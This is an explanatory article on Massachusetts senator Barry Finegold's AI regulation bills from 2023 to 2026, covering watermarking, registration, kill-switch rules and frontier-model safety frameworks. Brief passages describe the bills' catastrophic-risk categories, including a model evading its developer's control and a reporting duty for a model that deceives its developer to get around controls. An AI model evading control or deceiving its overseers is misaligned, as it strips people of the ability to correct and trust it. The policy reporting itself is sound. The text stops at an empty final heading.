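# Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold's bills to regulate generative AI

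## Who is Barry Finegold, and what does he say about the risks of AI?

Barry Finegold is a Democratic state senator in Massachusetts who has been trying since January 2023 to regulate the companies that build AI. His first bill, which he and his staff wrote partly with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, covered issues such as privacy, plagiarism and discrimination, and did not become law. His second, from early 2025, addressed catastrophes that the most powerful AI models might cause, and a legislative committee rewrote it that October. In July 2026 the state Senate added a stronger version of the rewritten rules to a large economic development bill and passed that bill. The House had already passed its own version, and in early December 2026 the two chambers were still negotiating.

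Finegold is from Andover and represents the Second Essex and Middlesex district, north of Boston. He is Senate chair of the Joint Committee on Economic Development and Emerging Technologies, so part of his job is to attract the AI companies he wants to regulate. The 2026 bill he steered through the Senate has both aims. According to the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026), it authorizes $75 million for developing and applying AI, and it lets the attorney general sue major AI developers that break the new safety rules. His other bills of the 2025–2026 session, listed on his Massachusetts Legislature profile, include one on telling consumers when they are chatting with software, one on data privacy, and one that would let the state hold bitcoin.

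The 2023 bill, the 2025 bill and the 2026 Senate text all use a model's size to help decide whether their rules apply. The 2023 bill set its threshold at one billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, as Governing's *Massachusetts Lawmaker Uses ChatGPT to Draft Bill Limiting Its Use* reported. The later texts measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros.

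### How a bill moves through the Legislature

Massachusetts has 160 representatives and 40 senators, who work in two-year sessions. A bill normally goes first to a joint committee of members from both chambers, which holds a public hearing and then recommends for or against the bill. Finegold's 2025 bill went to the Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity, whose Senate chair is Michael Moore of Millbury. Under the *Joint Rules Agreement of the 194th General Court of Massachusetts*, senators on a joint committee now vote only on Senate bills and representatives only on House bills, though they still hear testimony together.

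On October 16, 2025, a committee reported a new draft of Finegold's Senate bill 37, replacing its text with Senate bill 2630. A committee can do this when it likes a bill's aim but not its wording.

Costlier bills go next to the Committee on Ways and Means, which handles the budget in each chamber and can redraft a bill again. In July 2026 the Senate's committee voted 16 to 0 to send its redraft of the economic development bill to the floor.

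When the two chambers pass different versions, a conference committee of three senators and three representatives tries to agree on one text. Each chamber must then accept or reject that text, which members may not amend, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's glossary. This gives six people a good deal of power over a bill with hundreds of unrelated provisions.

The joint rules restrict formal sessions after July 31 of the second year, except for reports from conference committees formed by that date. Members must have at least 24 hours between the filing of a report and the vote. The final deadline is the end of the term on January 5, 2027. Any bill that has not reached Governor Maura Healey by then expires, and its sponsors have to start over (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*).

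### 2023 and 2024: plagiarism, misinformation and elections

Finegold filed his first AI bill on January 20, 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, and gave several interviews within days. At that point he worried mostly about deception. He told WBZ NewsRadio that the technology is open to abuse when nobody can tell where writing came from or who is using the tool. People might pass off a chatbot's work as their own, or present its output as coming from a trusted source. He also asked whether the technology would displace "subjective thinking" and people's jobs, and said some of this was inevitable.

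In an interview with the news site MassLive that Governing republished, Finegold said the most important thing in the bill was a watermark, a built-in signal that a machine wrote the text. He said New York City's public schools would not have banned ChatGPT if it had carried one.

Finegold argued for acting right away because of what had happened with Facebook. He told MassLive that fifteen years earlier, people had not realized how influential the company would become, and government had failed to provide "proper guardrails". In *Massachusetts could rein in ChatGPT* (2023), he told Axios that governments had spent a decade catching up on online privacy and social media and should not fall behind again on chatbots. He said in an interview for Governing's *Lawmakers Experiment With ChatGPT to Write Bills*, "We can't be late to the game."

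Finegold argues that rules are easier to establish while an industry is young. His argument applies equally to faked term papers and far worse harms, and it doesn't require an estimate of how dangerous AI is. That may be why he has kept using it while the harms he talks about have changed almost completely.

Finegold was careful from the start not to sound hostile to the companies. He told MassLive that the bill was not meant to make ChatGPT and its competitors feel like "the enemy", since they could "do a lot of good". He told the *Boston Globe*, as quoted by LexisNexis, that he wanted safeguards that "can help this technology grow without having negative consequences". His office went further and presented regulation as a service to the industry. A spokesperson told Li, in *State Senator drafts legislation to regulate tools like ChatGPT*, that guardrails would give everyone in the field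 "some rules to play by".

By May 2024 Finegold had turned his attention to elections. Earlier that year, New Hampshire voters had received robocalls that used AI to imitate President Joe Biden's voice. GBH News (2024) described a State House hearing room where Lucas Hansen, of the nonprofit Civic AI Security Program, demonstrated AI tools on one of Finegold's aides, Dennis Rosner. Using Rosner's LinkedIn profile and a YouTube clip, Hansen drafted a personalized email about a nonexistent clean energy tax and prepared to fake Rosner's voice. He also produced a fake *New York Times* article about Rosner being fired for leaking data to China.

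Finegold was sponsoring a separate bill against deepfakes, meaning AI-made imitations of real people. It would have banned deceptive deepfakes of candidates or parties in the 90 days before an election unless they carried a disclaimer. He was also trying to get the same language into the state budget. "Democracy is at its best when people know the truth," he told GBH.

### 2025: catastrophe enters the argument

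In January 2025 Finegold told a meeting of real estate executives in Boston that Massachusetts had missed its chance to regulate social media 10 or 15 years before. He said he was about to file "a much more comprehensive bill", with guardrails "similar to what California has done". When Van Voorhis (2025), who covered the meeting for the newsletter *Contrarian Boston*, asked which measures he meant, Finegold declined to say. Van Voorhis could only point to California's recent laws on disclosing training data and on deepfakes, which were not the subject of the bill Finegold filed.

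He explained himself at much greater length that May, on a panel at the WBUR Festival, which a Boston public radio station puts on. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Is Business Broken?* (2025) includes the transcript. Much of what he said concerned ordinary economic life. His first example of why AI needs regulation was ticket-buying software that empties a Taylor Swift concert before fans can get in, which the state had banned the year before. (That stretches the term "artificial intelligence" a fair way.)

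Finegold was uneasy about jobs. He took seriously a forecast, which he attributed to the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that half of white-collar jobs could disappear and unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent. He said he had never had so many calls from parents whose children could not find an internship or a first job, though he acknowledged that a recession might be the cause. He guessed that the change would be gradual but faster than the one the internet brought, taking perhaps five years instead of 25.

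Finegold said that people who are not "fringe", including some of the smartest in the world, think AI could cause a catastrophic event within the next 20 years. He asked why it would be so bad for a major company's model to have a kill switch, a means of shutting it down completely, and why not protect whistleblowers. His bill, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety*, already included both measures, according to the summary he wrote for the Massachusetts Legislature's page on it.

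The 20-year figure is the closest he came to an estimate, and he attributed it to others without naming them. He gave no probability and did not describe how such an event might happen.

Andrei Hagiu, a professor of information systems at Boston University, pressed on exactly that gap. He had never heard a reasonably articulated, scientific account of how an existential catastrophe would happen, he said. Yet he was fairly comfortable with a kill switch, much more so than with a cap on the number of parameters, an idea he called "absolutely silly". (Finegold's 2023 bill had used a parameter count only to decide which models it covered, and set no ceiling.)

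Hagiu also asked why the law should require a kill switch when companies already have strong reasons not to be irresponsible. Asu Ozdaglar, who heads MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, answered that companies were racing to release new capabilities and that it was not clear that worry about their reputations was holding them back. Finegold's argument depends on something like her answer, because a law would make little difference to a firm that would install the switch anyway.

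When the host asked each panelist for one policy to adopt the next day, Finegold named reporting by developers, a kill switch and whistleblower protection. He did not think these measures "would disrupt a lot".

Finegold spent as much time on stage talking about growth as about danger. He said Massachusetts had a "golden goose" in its venture capital and he did not want to "blow it up". He returned to Facebook, which began about a mile from where he was sitting, and blamed Meta's algorithms for body image problems among girls. He then insisted that guardrails need not come at the expense of a thriving AI economy, but gave no evidence about what similar rules had cost companies elsewhere.

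On the panel, Finegold also opposed barring states from regulating AI for ten years, which the US House of Representatives had voted to do that week. He said state lawmakers should keep the power to act because "we don't know what we don't know". But he completely agreed that companies cannot live with 50 different AI policies, and said the federal government should be writing the rules. In the meantime, he was working with a state senator in California and another in New York, whom he did not name, on what he hoped would become a "universal AI bill" that every state could use.

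He made the same argument at the committee hearing on his bill on September 11, 2025. According to the State House News Service in *Lawmakers eyeing regulation seem torn over AI risks, rewards* (2025), he said Massachusetts was behind New York, California and Colorado and should align with them so that its laws would be competitive and not punitive. But Brianna January, of the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, said at the same hearing that Colorado's own officials had come to regret the state's law, and warned that New York's bill would discourage startups that hoped to grow large.

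### 2026: "We can do both"

When Finegold spoke to business audiences in 2026, he was mostly enthusiastic about AI. He told a Merrimack Valley Chamber of Commerce breakfast that he uses it for research and to help write his speeches. "We can't hide from technology of the future," he said, as reported in Government Technology's *‘We Have to Embrace’ AI, Massachusetts State Senator Says*.

When Senate leaders presented the economic development bill on July 16, Finegold said, "These guardrails will keep us safe, but also keep us competitive" (State House News Service, *Duplex allowance, AI regulation packed into $325 million Senate bill*, 2026). A week later, in the Massachusetts Senate's announcement of the bill's passage, he said the bill would foster innovation "while ensuring catastrophic risk never occurs".

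That is the strongest claim he has made for any of his bills, and it goes too far, because safety plans and outside checks can only make a disaster less likely. He also does not say in that statement what he expects to happen without the law. His warnings have shifted from plagiarism to mass harm, but he has not said in any of these appearances how likely he thinks a catastrophe is or which kind worries him most.

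On September 29, 2026, Finegold spoke at an Axios event in Boston sponsored by Anthropic, which has endorsed the Senate's AI rules. According to *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026), he said that states should not be pursuing AI legislation at all, but that "the federal government is not doing anything". He said states like Massachusetts would therefore keep acting until a federal law was in place.

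This is consistent with what he said in 2025 if he was objecting then to Congress blocking state regulation without setting federal rules in its place. He has not said how strong a federal law would have to be before Massachusetts should defer to it. He would have to decide that if Congress passed a weak national standard that overrode state laws.

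## What would the 2023 bill drafted with ChatGPT have required, and why did it fail?

Senate Bill 31 would have required companies that operate large generative AI models to register with the attorney general and follow six operating standards. The bill is only about 600 words long, and many of its problems come from omissions. Legislators never voted it down, but a committee merged it into a cybersecurity bill at the end of 2023, and that bill went no further.

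### How the office wrote it

Finegold's office used ChatGPT partly as a demonstration. A spokesperson told Li that the point was to "illustrate its power".

ChatGPT sometimes refused to draft a bill or stopped halfway through an answer, according to Governing. It also sometimes repeated what the staff had typed, and it did not fully follow the format of the Massachusetts General Laws. The staff had to supply several of the main ideas. Finegold told WBZ NewsRadio that they added the attorney general's role, the risk assessments and the material on plagiarism. ChatGPT then defined a key term, expanded the operating standards and clarified how registration would work, the spokesperson said.

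Finegold and his office both said the chatbot got them 70 percent of the way, which was an impression of how close the draft came to a usable bill rather than a count of words.

The bill's closing section attributes any errors to "its human authors" and not to the language model. Finegold's office told Axios that ChatGPT added this disclaimer without being asked. It would have become part of the law if the bill had passed. Andrew Sellars, a Boston University law professor, told Li that people who edit an AI draft have a solid argument that they are its authors, so the disclaimer may have been legally correct on that point. He found the rest of the bill "a bit vapid and a bit empty".

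Representative Josh Cutler of Pembroke filed a ChatGPT-drafted bill on the use of AI in mental health services four days before Finegold filed his. The House sent Cutler's bill to a study order in June 2024 (Plural Policy, *An Act regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, 2023).

### Which companies it covered

The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (2023) would have applied to any company "operating" a machine learning model that has at least one billion parameters and generates text or other output. A company running the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, would have had to register because that version had 1.5 billion parameters, while the smallest version, with 124 million, would have been exempt. GPT-2 was already badly out of date by the time Finegold filed the bill, and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters.

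The bill had no minimum revenue, number of users or training cost, and no exemption for research. A five-person firm that downloaded a free model and ran it on a rented server would have had the same duties as OpenAI. The model's developer might have had none, because the bill covered operating a model and did not mention developing or releasing one.

The bill did not define "operating" either. Suppose a company sells a tutoring app that sends each question to OpenAI's model and shows the student the answer. OpenAI would surely be covered, but the company could argue that OpenAI operates the model, and the attorney general would have had to decide whether the company was covered too.

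The bill's threshold of one billion parameters makes sense for the harms it aimed to prevent, since even a small model can help a student cheat, reveal personal details from its training data or treat job applicants unfairly. The threshold would be very low for a bill meant to regulate powerful AI.

That is a better argument for the low number than for counting parameters. A model with 900 million parameters could do the same things and escape the law, and developers keep getting better results from smaller models. A parameter count also doesn't show how many people use a model or whether its operator can afford a compliance department. The main duties in Finegold's later texts apply to much larger companies.

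### The operating standards

Under the first standard, the model "shall not be used" to discriminate against people based on characteristics protected by state or federal law. This seems to make a company responsible for how its customers use the model. If a landlord asked a chatbot to rank applicants and it marked down everyone born abroad, the landlord, the company or both might have broken the rule. This example supports Sellars, who told Li that the provisions on discrimination and plagiarism needed more definition.

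Companies would also have had to take reasonable security measures to protect the personal data used in training. They would have had to delete the data, or remove identifying details from it, once they no longer needed it for the model's intended purpose. A company could have kept data for years by saying it was still improving the model.

Another standard would have required companies to carry out regular risk assessments, and to reduce the foreseeable risks they found as well as list them. But the bill did not specify how often to do the assessments, and it did not require companies to show the results to the attorney general or anyone else. Li writes that companies would register with the "District Attorney's office" for these assessments, but under the bill they would have registered with the attorney general and done the assessments themselves.

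### The watermark

The watermark requirement drew the sharpest technical criticism. Sellars told Li he saw no technical way to do what the bill proposed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, told the committee in its *Written Comments MA S.31* (2023) that watermarks were not foolproof and that people could probably get around them with other tools.

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words a language model chooses. The model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. In a common method, a secret key determines a "green list" of possible tokens at each step, and the model slightly favors them. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check whether a passage contains more green tokens than chance would produce. The check needs a reasonable amount of text, and rewriting the passage replaces many of the tokens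 that the check depends on.

Research from 2025 and 2026 largely supports the critics' point about rewriting. In one experiment in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a second AI model paraphrased watermarked passages while mostly keeping their meaning. The detector caught 34.9 percent of the passages from one model and 57 percent from another. It wrongly flagged at most 1.1 percent of paraphrased text that had no watermark. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports lower detection rates for a watermark designed for freely downloadable models. At a false alarm rate of about 1 percent, the detector caught 32 percent of passages after one rewrite and 17 percent after three.

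So a watermark would catch many students who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged, but miss many who run it through a paraphrasing tool first. It also couldn't identify text from models without watermarks, including the small models this bill exempted. Finegold was optimistic to claim that New York's schools would not have banned a watermarked ChatGPT.

Still, a safeguard can be worth having even if determined people can beat it. The European Union has since adopted a similar rule in its AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. The rule has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and to older ones since December 2. A voluntary code of practice, which the law firm Freshfields describes in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), calls for watermarks on free-form text longer than 200 tokens and for detection tools that are normally free.

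The European rules leave more room for failure than Finegold's did. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* requires marking methods to be reliable and robust only "as far as technically feasible". It exempts very short text, while Senate Bill 31 applied to "all text", including one-word answers. Because watermark detection is less reliable in free-form text, the code gives only specialists access to it, as the law firm PLMJ explains in *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), so a schoolteacher might not be able to use it.

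Finegold's bill let a company provide an "authentication process" instead of a watermark, so that a user could find out whether its model had produced a particular output. The company might keep a log of everything the model wrote and let people search it. This partly answers Sellars's objection, because logging is possible. But a simple search would miss paraphrased text, and a permanent record of people's conversations would be hard to reconcile with the bill's own rule on deleting data. PLMJ notes that the European code treats logging as suitable for text but insufficient by itself.

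### Consent and scraped data

The bill would have required a company to obtain informed consent from individuals "before collecting, using or disclosing their data". That wording covers people whether or not they have used the product. Governing described the requirement as consent from users, which would be much easier to obtain.

CCIA objected that the clause was not limited to AI. A company that ran both a chatbot and an email service would have needed consent for the email data too, which could have interfered with spam filtering. This was a fair reading of the text, but the problem was easy to fix, and CCIA itself proposed limiting the clause to data used for the AI model.

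Even with that change, the clause would have created a much bigger problem for training data. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text copied, or "scraped," from public websites, and they cannot ask everyone whose words or personal details appear there for consent. Taken literally, the clause could have kept companies from using most existing models in Massachusetts, because nobody had asked for consent before collecting the data.

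Supporters could reply that posting something publicly is different from agreeing to its use in a commercial product. Sellars told Li that scraping probably did not violate the federal anti-hacking law, but that biometric privacy laws could apply to someone who gathers faces to build facial analysis tools. A consent rule for sensitive data like face scans would be defensible, but the bill did not distinguish such data from other material, such as restaurant reviews.

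### Registration and enforcement

Companies would have had 90 days to register after the law took effect, which would itself have happened 90 days after passage. A company already operating a covered model would therefore have had about six months in all. It would have had to give the attorney general:

- its name and contact information;
- a description of the model, including its capacity, training data, intended use, design process and methodologies;
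- information on how it collects, stores and secures data.

The description of a model's training data is the most demanding item, but the work involved depends on how detailed it must be. Both "text from public websites" and a list of every website would describe the data. The bill left the level of detail to the attorney general, who would have had to write regulations to carry out the law.

The attorney general would also have kept a public registry of "all companies registered", which could mean a list of names or the complete filings. Publishing the complete filings could have revealed training methods that a company regards as trade secrets, and the bill contained no exemption for trade secrets.

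The bill also did not require companies to update their registrations. OpenAI could have described the model behind ChatGPT, replaced the model a month later and left the old description on file. The registration deadline ran from the law's effective date, so it would already have passed for a company founded two years later. The attorney general could probably have fixed both problems by regulation, but a registry of such a fast-moving industry needed a rule on updates from the start.

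The bill let the attorney general sue under section 4 of chapter 93A, the state's consumer protection law. That section lists the remedies, which CCIA overlooked when it complained that the bill authorized an action without specifying the relief. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4* lets a court order a company to stop breaking the law and to repay people who lost money or property. If the company knew or should have known it was breaking the law, the court can also make it pay a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation and the state's investigation and legal costs. Violating an injunction can cost up to $10,000 each time. The attorney general must normally give the company five days' notice and a chance to talk before suing.

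Finegold's bill did not specify what counted as a single violation. A company that released a million answers without a watermark would face a maximum penalty of $5 billion if each answer counted as a violation, or $5,000 if they all counted as one.

Finegold's bill also lacked a sentence declaring that breaking its rules would violate section 2 of the same chapter. Section 4 applies to practices that section 2 makes unlawful, so without that sentence a company's lawyers could have argued that the penalties did not apply.

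CCIA's stronger objection was that the bill left nearly all the details to the attorney general. The attorney general would have had to decide what counted as operating a model, a violation and an adequate description, which is most of what a company would want to know. There was a case for leaving details to regulations, since they are easier to revise than statutes and the technology was changing quickly, but the bill left too much undefined.

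### Why it went nowhere

The bill got attention early because it was unusual in seeking to put duties on companies straight away. Lawmakers in at least 28 states had introduced AI bills or resolutions by March 2023, according to LexisNexis, but most of these proposed creating task forces, commissions or agencies.

Finegold had little visible support in the Legislature. The Senate referred his bill to the technology committee on February 16, as FastDemocracy's *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (2023) shows, and the committee held its hearing on July 13. His only cosponsor, Senator Adam Gomez, had signed on three days earlier. The bill was one of 40 on the agenda, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Hearing Details* (2023), and the hearing lasted three hours and 20 minutes, an average of five minutes per bill.

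Much of the discussion of AI was about a different proposal, for a commission to study how state agencies use automated decisions. Banker & Tradesman reported that witnesses warned about biased software in government. One committee member, Representative Jeffrey Turco, called himself "totally ignorant on this AI stuff" and asked for an example of how a computer system could be biased.

On the morning of the hearing, Garrity and Kashinsky (2023) wrote in *ChatGPT enters legislative chat*, an edition of Politico's Massachusetts newsletter, that the Legislature seemed in no rush to regulate AI and that outside groups were concentrating on data privacy. Finegold told them that the federal government had a responsibility to act, and that a patchwork of state laws could make chatbots "almost impossible to regulate". This was an odd thing for the sponsor of a state bill to say, and it gave his colleagues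 a reason to wait.

On December 28, 2023, the committee combined 13 bills, including Finegold's, into a new draft, Senate bill 2539. Most of the others concerned cyberattacks, data breaches and the security of state computer systems. The draft's stated purpose was to regulate "cybersecurity and artificial intelligence", according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill S.2539* (2023). Finegold's was the only one of the 13 with AI in its title, so the AI part of that purpose presumably came from his bill. Cybersecurity was listed first, though, and the summary on the tracking site BillTrack50 (2023) begins with a new state cybersecurity board.

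The committee sent the new draft to Senate Ways and Means the same day, and it was still there when the session ended. By spring 2024, lawmakers were working on narrower AI rules. The House budget included a disclaimer requirement for AI in campaign messages, and the two chambers were negotiating a ban on sharing AI-generated explicit images of people without their consent, GBH News reported. Both measures addressed harms that legislators could easily picture, without requiring them to define a technical term like "parameter".

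In January 2025, Michael Moore, the committee's Senate chair, filed *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025), a similar version of the combined bill. In March 2026 it was back in the Senate Ways and Means Committee.

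## What did his 2025 bill ask of the largest AI developers, and how was it rewritten?

Senate Bill 37, which Finegold filed on January 17, 2025, would have made it illegal to release a very large AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It would also have required developers to hire an outside investigator every year and to be able to shut their models down. A committee rewrote the bill that October, removing all three rules but keeping a duty to write, publish and follow a safety plan.

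Both versions come largely from California legislation. Finegold's original bill follows the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) almost clause by clause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The rewrite is just as close to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Newsom signed that milder law on September 29, 2025.

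### Which models and which harms

Under the text published by the Massachusetts Legislature, a "covered model" was one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a computing cost above $100 million. The developer would estimate the cost using average cloud prices. A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on new data), if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

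Unlike the 2023 bill, this one would have left out universities and almost every startup.

The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which a covered model had to cause or "materially enable". The bill listed:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
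- other grave harms that the attorney general considers comparable.

The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a company could not tell whether ten deaths would be enough. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as chemistry that a terrorist looked up with a chatbot but could have found in any textbook.

### From training to release

The main things a company would have needed before training a covered model were cybersecurity good enough to resist sophisticated, well-funded attackers, the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, and a written safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the company would test for dangerous capabilities and when it would shut the model down. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it.

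Finegold's summary for the Massachusetts Legislature describes the shutdown rule as a "killswitch" for the entire system "and any spinoffs". The bill's definition was narrower, covering only the copies and modified versions that the developer controls. If a company published its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone could run a copy, and the bill would not have required the company to be able to shut that copy down.

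Before releasing the model, the company had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model or use it internally for anything beyond training and testing.

The release ban was the bill's strongest rule and also its vaguest, because the text didn't define how much risk was unreasonable. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the attorney general would have had to consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how rigorously it investigated risks, and how the protocol compared with those of companies training models of similar size. That comparison would help catch an unusually careless company, but it would be much less useful if the whole industry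 were careless.

The duties would continue once a model was in use. An outside investigator would check each year whether the company was obeying the law, and the company would publish the report with sensitive parts removed. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would sign a yearly statement that included the risk that the protocol might not be enough. The company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The theft of a model's weights would count as an incident, even if nobody had been hurt, as long as it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

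The bill would also have required large data centers to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut that customer off. The rule would have applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

The bill would have allowed penalties of up to 5 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a developer's first violation, and up to 15 percent for later ones. California's SB 1047 had set those maximums at 10 and 30 percent. Finegold's bill also set penalties for data centers and outside auditors at half the amounts in SB 1047.

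These percentage fines applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A company that only failed to publish its protocol would not have faced such a fine, though the attorney general could have asked a court to order it to comply.

Under the whistleblower rules, a developer could not stop employees from telling the attorney general or another public body about a violation, or retaliate against them for doing so. The rules also protected employees who warned that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the rest of the law to apply and the company had broken no rule. Contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks were covered too. Developers would also have needed an anonymous internal channel for complaints, with monthly updates to the person who complained.

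Some of the differences from SB 1047 look accidental. The California bill's definition of a model's "derivatives" included copies with changes "unrelated to fine-tuning", but Finegold's uses "related" instead. Read literally, his wording would have made the original developer responsible for taking reasonable care over cheaply fine-tuned copies that the California definition left out. A company that gives its model away could have had this duty for thousands of copies made by strangers.

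### The September hearing

The committee heard the bill and 13 others on September 11, 2025, in a session that lasted two hours and 23 minutes, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity* (2025). Much of the testimony was about jobs, and union leaders supported a separate bill on workplace surveillance and automated hiring decisions. In the State House News Service account of the hearing, Finegold is the only person who speaks in support of Senate Bill 37.

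Brianna January of Chamber of Progress suggested that companies leaving New York might choose Massachusetts. She warned that the spending threshold in New York's bill would discourage startups, but Finegold's bill had one too.

This is a weak objection to Finegold's bill. A company that can spend $100 million training one model can afford to write a safety protocol, and few founders would choose a city based on a rule that might apply to them once they spend that much. January's argument would also count against any rule that exempts small firms, including many that startups like.

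Her group had also opposed SB 1047, the California bill on which Finegold's was modeled. In *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE*, a letter to California lawmakers, O'Boyle (2024) argued that the bill threatened advances in education and medicine. He praised one part, a plan for a public computing cluster, which Finegold had left out of his bill.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised a better objection. In written testimony titled *Bills Related to Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms*, Mittelsteadt (2025) named no particular bill but warned that state transparency rules would conflict. Experts keep replacing the tests they use to evaluate AI, he wrote, so anything Massachusetts required was "almost certain to measure and report inconsistently with competing states". He also feared that heavy rules could delay AI tools that find software flaws or prevent car crashes.

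The worry about conflicting rules did apply to Senate Bill 37, though his example of a consumer in Fall River seeing the same service labeled "AI" on one block and "not AI" a few streets away has little to do with catastrophic risk. California had rejected the bill that Senate Bill 37 was based on, so Massachusetts would have been enforcing duties that California developers did not face at home.

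### The October rewrite

The new draft, Senate Bill 2630, addressed that worry by copying an existing law, California's SB 53. Its text has a filing date of October 8, nine days after Newsom signed the California law. The committee's senators backed the draft unanimously, and Senator Michael Moore's *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025) acknowledged the California model.

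The Massachusetts Legislature's text of the bill defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and sets no minimum training cost. Most of the serious duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that makes such models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

The rewritten bill replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The casualty threshold is clearer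 than the earlier "mass casualties", although the damage threshold is twice as high.

A large developer would have to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces these risks, how it protects unreleased models and how it uses outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, it would publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments. It would also send the attorney general summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers would publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses.

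| | Senate Bill 37 | Senate Bill 2630 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus large-scale fine-tuning | Over 10^26 operations, later training included |
| Safety plan | Detailed protocol before training | Published framework, for large developers |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside investigation | Required | Not required |
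| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 5% of training compute cost, then 15% | $1 million per violation |

The biggest loss in the redraft was the ban on unsafe release. A company could find that its model posed a serious catastrophic risk, publish a summary of that finding and release the model anyway. The law would require companies to follow their own frameworks, so the attorney general could act if a release violated one. But the company could change its framework first, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

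The rewrite also dropped the rules for data centers and the kill switch, although Finegold had named the kill switch among his priorities on the WBUR panel in May. Without the yearly investigation, the attorney general would have to rely mainly on what companies and whistleblowers reported. The Senate restored outside checks in July 2026.

The redraft weakened the incident rules by counting the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a company's best model, the company might not have to report it until somebody got hurt. The redraft did add one useful early warning, requiring a company to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

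The redraft was stronger in some places. It let the attorney general fine a large developer for failing to file a report or making a false statement, even if no harm had occurred. Its whistleblower rules protected fewer people, mainly employees whose job is to manage safety risks, but made it easier for them to win in court. Once an employee showed that their warning had contributed to their dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

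According to SB 53's opening findings, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. A company that complied with the California law would have had little more to do in Massachusetts than send its reports to a second office. The redraft is therefore easy to comply with, but its main effect would be to let another attorney general sue, which would be valuable if California enforced its law weakly. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had also enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

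Finegold had told the committee that Massachusetts should align with other states, and the redraft took that approach. The redraft is harder to reconcile with the urgency of his warnings about catastrophe.

### Money and computing power

Both versions would create an Artificial Intelligence Innovation Trust Fund to give grants to companies and researchers and to support programs for AI entrepreneurs. Neither provides any money for the fund, which would depend on later appropriations and gifts. Under Finegold's original bill, the fines would have gone to the state's General Fund rather than the trust fund. Both versions have the secretary of elder affairs certify the trust fund's revenue estimates, presumably because someone copied the language from an unrelated fund.

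The redraft added MassCompute, a proposed public cloud computing cluster that would give researchers and others access to computing power they could not otherwise afford. A 14-member consortium would plan it, estimate its cost and report by January 1, 2027, but only if the Legislature provided funding. Moore's announcement called MassCompute the bill's "primary objective" and described it as a permanent board that would write AI rules with the attorney general. The bill's text gives it a smaller role, saying the attorney general may write the rules "in consultation with MassCompute", though it is unclear how a computing cluster would be consulted.

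The trust fund would have added to an existing program. According to State House News Service's *Biz Chief Warns Against ‘Hasty Overregulation’ of AI* (2026), a 2024 economic development law included $100 million to create the Massachusetts AI Hub, which supports research and startups. Finegold's bill used that law's list of key industries to determine which companies could receive grants. His other AI bills, on election deepfakes, data privacy and chatbot disclosure, had narrower aims. In 2025 the committee advanced an election misinformation bill from Moore that also applied in the 90 days before a vote, whether or not AI produced the false information.

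### The problem with 10^26

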